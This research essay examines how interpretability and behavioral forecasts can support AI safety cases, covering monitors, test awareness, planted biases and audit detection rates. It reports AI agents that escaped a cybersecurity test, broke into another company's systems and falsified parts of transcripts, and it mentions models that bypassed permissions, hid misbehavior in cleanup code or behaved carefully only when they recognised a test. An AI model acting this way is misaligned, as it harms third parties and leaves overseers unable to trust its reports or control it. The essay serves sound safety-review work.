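Anthropic probably uses interpretability more in its safety assessments than any other large developer. Its interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models' activations and investigating incidents. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but Lindsey says they aren't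 yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team typically finds transcripts of concerning behavior and then looks for important features that were active in them. The resulting explanation fits those transcripts after the fact. The team can then use the features to monitor other transcripts, where a correct warning is a prediction.

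Anthropic also used interpretability in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that a tool for translating activations into text revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. These findings described what the model was representing in tests it had already taken, so only the later checks tested predictions, even though the audit took place before deployment.

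The same is true of many claims in system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. In a blog post about their study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss two such claims from recent Anthropic system cards. One was that a model had considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions, and the other was that a model knew its cleanup code was hiding misbehavior. They point out that researchers often take such readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

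These claims are about what a model believed, but readers are likely to draw conclusions about what it would do. The model's belief that the bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if it would not have gone ahead if it had thought the bypass was not legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues think that researchers should ideally test this by changing the prompt or the activations, and that until the tools improve, causal claims based on their output are only suggestive. They add that most of these case studies don't compare the tool's output with what someone could have learned from the transcript alone.

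This criticism seems right, and the problem would be easy to fix. Before looking at any activations, someone could write down what the transcript suggests and what they expect the model to do if the prompt changes. The reviewer would then know what the tool had added beyond the transcript.

OpenAI's published approach depends less on knowing mechanisms. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection that include alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A safety case like this can be convincing even if nobody knows which components produce a behavior.

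The company's September guidelines do call for causal explanations after something has gone wrong. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says that under the guidelines, researchers investigating a serious incident should run targeted ablation or resampling experiments to find out how the misbehavior arose in training. The resulting explanation will be fitted to the incident after the fact. If it also implies that a change to the training would prevent similar behavior, the company can test that prediction on the next model.

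### Rare behavior and behavior under test

Researchers can check forecasts about mild or common behavior, but a safety case is mostly about severe, rare behavior. Suppose the coding agent asks for permission before deleting anything in all 10,000 test jobs. An agent that failed to ask in 3 of every 10,000 jobs would have only a 5% chance of passing them all, so the true failure rate is probably lower than that. But if the company runs ten million jobs a month, a rate just below 3 in 10,000 would still mean nearly 3,000 unauthorized deletions a month.

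A well-supported mechanism might help here, because it gives a reason to expect the same behavior in cases too rare to sample. That works only if the same mechanism governs both mild and severe cases. The company could test this by predicting how the mechanism will respond to increasingly serious situations in an isolated environment, such as deleting a practice database and then deleting what looks like a customer's only backup.

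Researchers can also plant the feared behavior in a copy of the model and see whether their methods find it, but the auditing studies suggest that planted behavior may be unusually easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues see some reason for hope, however, because sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations than a simple coding mistake. Nobody should assume this without testing it, especially since the tools didn't help with the simple cases.

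Test results may also mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. All four hard forecasts in the example could succeed because the agent recognizes tests and is careful during them. This would be a failure at the deployment step, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

Unlike behavioral testing alone, interpretability may let researchers find a model's internal representation of being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses Anthropic's attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its motivating example. A company could predict that its agent will still ask for permission when researchers suppress this representation.

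Changing a model's activations can also cause misleading behavior. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, pushing models toward honesty often made them confess to misalignment they didn't have. The auditing agent then wasted time on false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. A company that suppresses test awareness should therefore make random changes of the same size to the activations, to see whether these alter the behavior just as much.

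### Showing that nothing else interferes

Researchers can't easily use forecasts to test the claim that no other mechanism overrides the one in the safety case, because they would have to name the situations in which an unknown mechanism would act. The agent might ask for permission whenever a deadline is close, as they forecast, and still fail to ask when a file name contains a certain word.

Failing to find an override is some evidence that there isn't one, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of an override. If a search finds such things 58% of the time when they exist and never gives false alarms, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to

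(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

The 58% is the success rate of the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' study. On the hardest models to audit, the average success rate across tools was only 22%. At that rate, finding nothing lowers the probability from 10% to about 8%. Both success rates are probably too optimistic for a safety argument, because the auditing agent had ten guesses and knew there was something to find.

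The company can estimate its own search's detection rate by planting overrides in copies of its agent and giving the copies to auditors who don't know which ones were altered. It should also include unaltered copies, because otherwise auditors who flag every copy would get a perfect score. Taylor and colleagues included harmless decoys for this reason.

A safety case can also depend less on this step. If the company gives the agent an account that cannot delete other people's files, an override can do much less harm. The reviewer can check the account's permissions without understanding the network.

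### When a transcript predicts just as well

If black-box methods forecast behavior as accurately as interpretability does, a company may see little reason to pay for both. Karvonen and colleagues directly measured the effects of several prompt edits in each of their investigations, which cost about $1 to $2 apiece. They also re-examined four published cases in which interpretability had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone.

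*Pando* (2026) tested forecasts on models trained to follow a known decision rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, along with the output of various tools, and had to forecast further decisions. When a model's explanations of its own rule were faithful, using those explanations worked at least as well as any white-box method. But a reviewer needs interpretability least when the model's explanations are already accurate.

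Black-box methods depend heavily on what models reveal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited models with planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often black-box auditors discovered it. Models may reveal less in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

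Transcripts can even be false. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and they reported that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Henry also notes that the investigators' report never mentions interpretability.

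Interpretability would not necessarily have done better. Henry himself quotes the Google DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long periods in complex environments, conditions that match this incident well. For behavior that the company can reproduce easily and safely, such as asking before deleting a spreadsheet, behavioral tests should carry most of the weight. Mechanistic evidence should count for what it adds to those tests, and it can add the most when a model may be hiding something or when the real test would be too dangerous to run.

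### Questions for a reviewer

OpenAI's guidelines give someone the job of arguing with the safety case. As 卜 reports, another member of the team writes a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the people responsible for the training have to respond. Each of the senior leaders who then review the case can veto the training run. Any of these people could put the following questions to researchers who rely on a mechanistic claim:

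1. What does the claim imply that the model will do, and what result would have made you give it up?
2. Which results had you, your software or your AI agents already seen when you settled on this explanation, and do you have dated records?
3. How many other explanations, analyses and forecasts did you try, and where can I see the ones that failed?
4. How often would a false explanation pass the same tests, and how did you estimate that?
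5. Could someone who had read only the transcripts have made the same forecasts?
6. Did you change the mechanism and correctly forecast the effect, or did you only observe it alongside the behavior?
7. How do your tests differ from deployment, and could the model have noticed the difference?
8. Has anyone trained or edited the model since you tested it?
9. When colleagues hide an overriding mechanism in a copy of the model, how often do you find it, and how often do you report one in a copy that has none?
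10. If your explanation is wrong, what else will prevent the harm?
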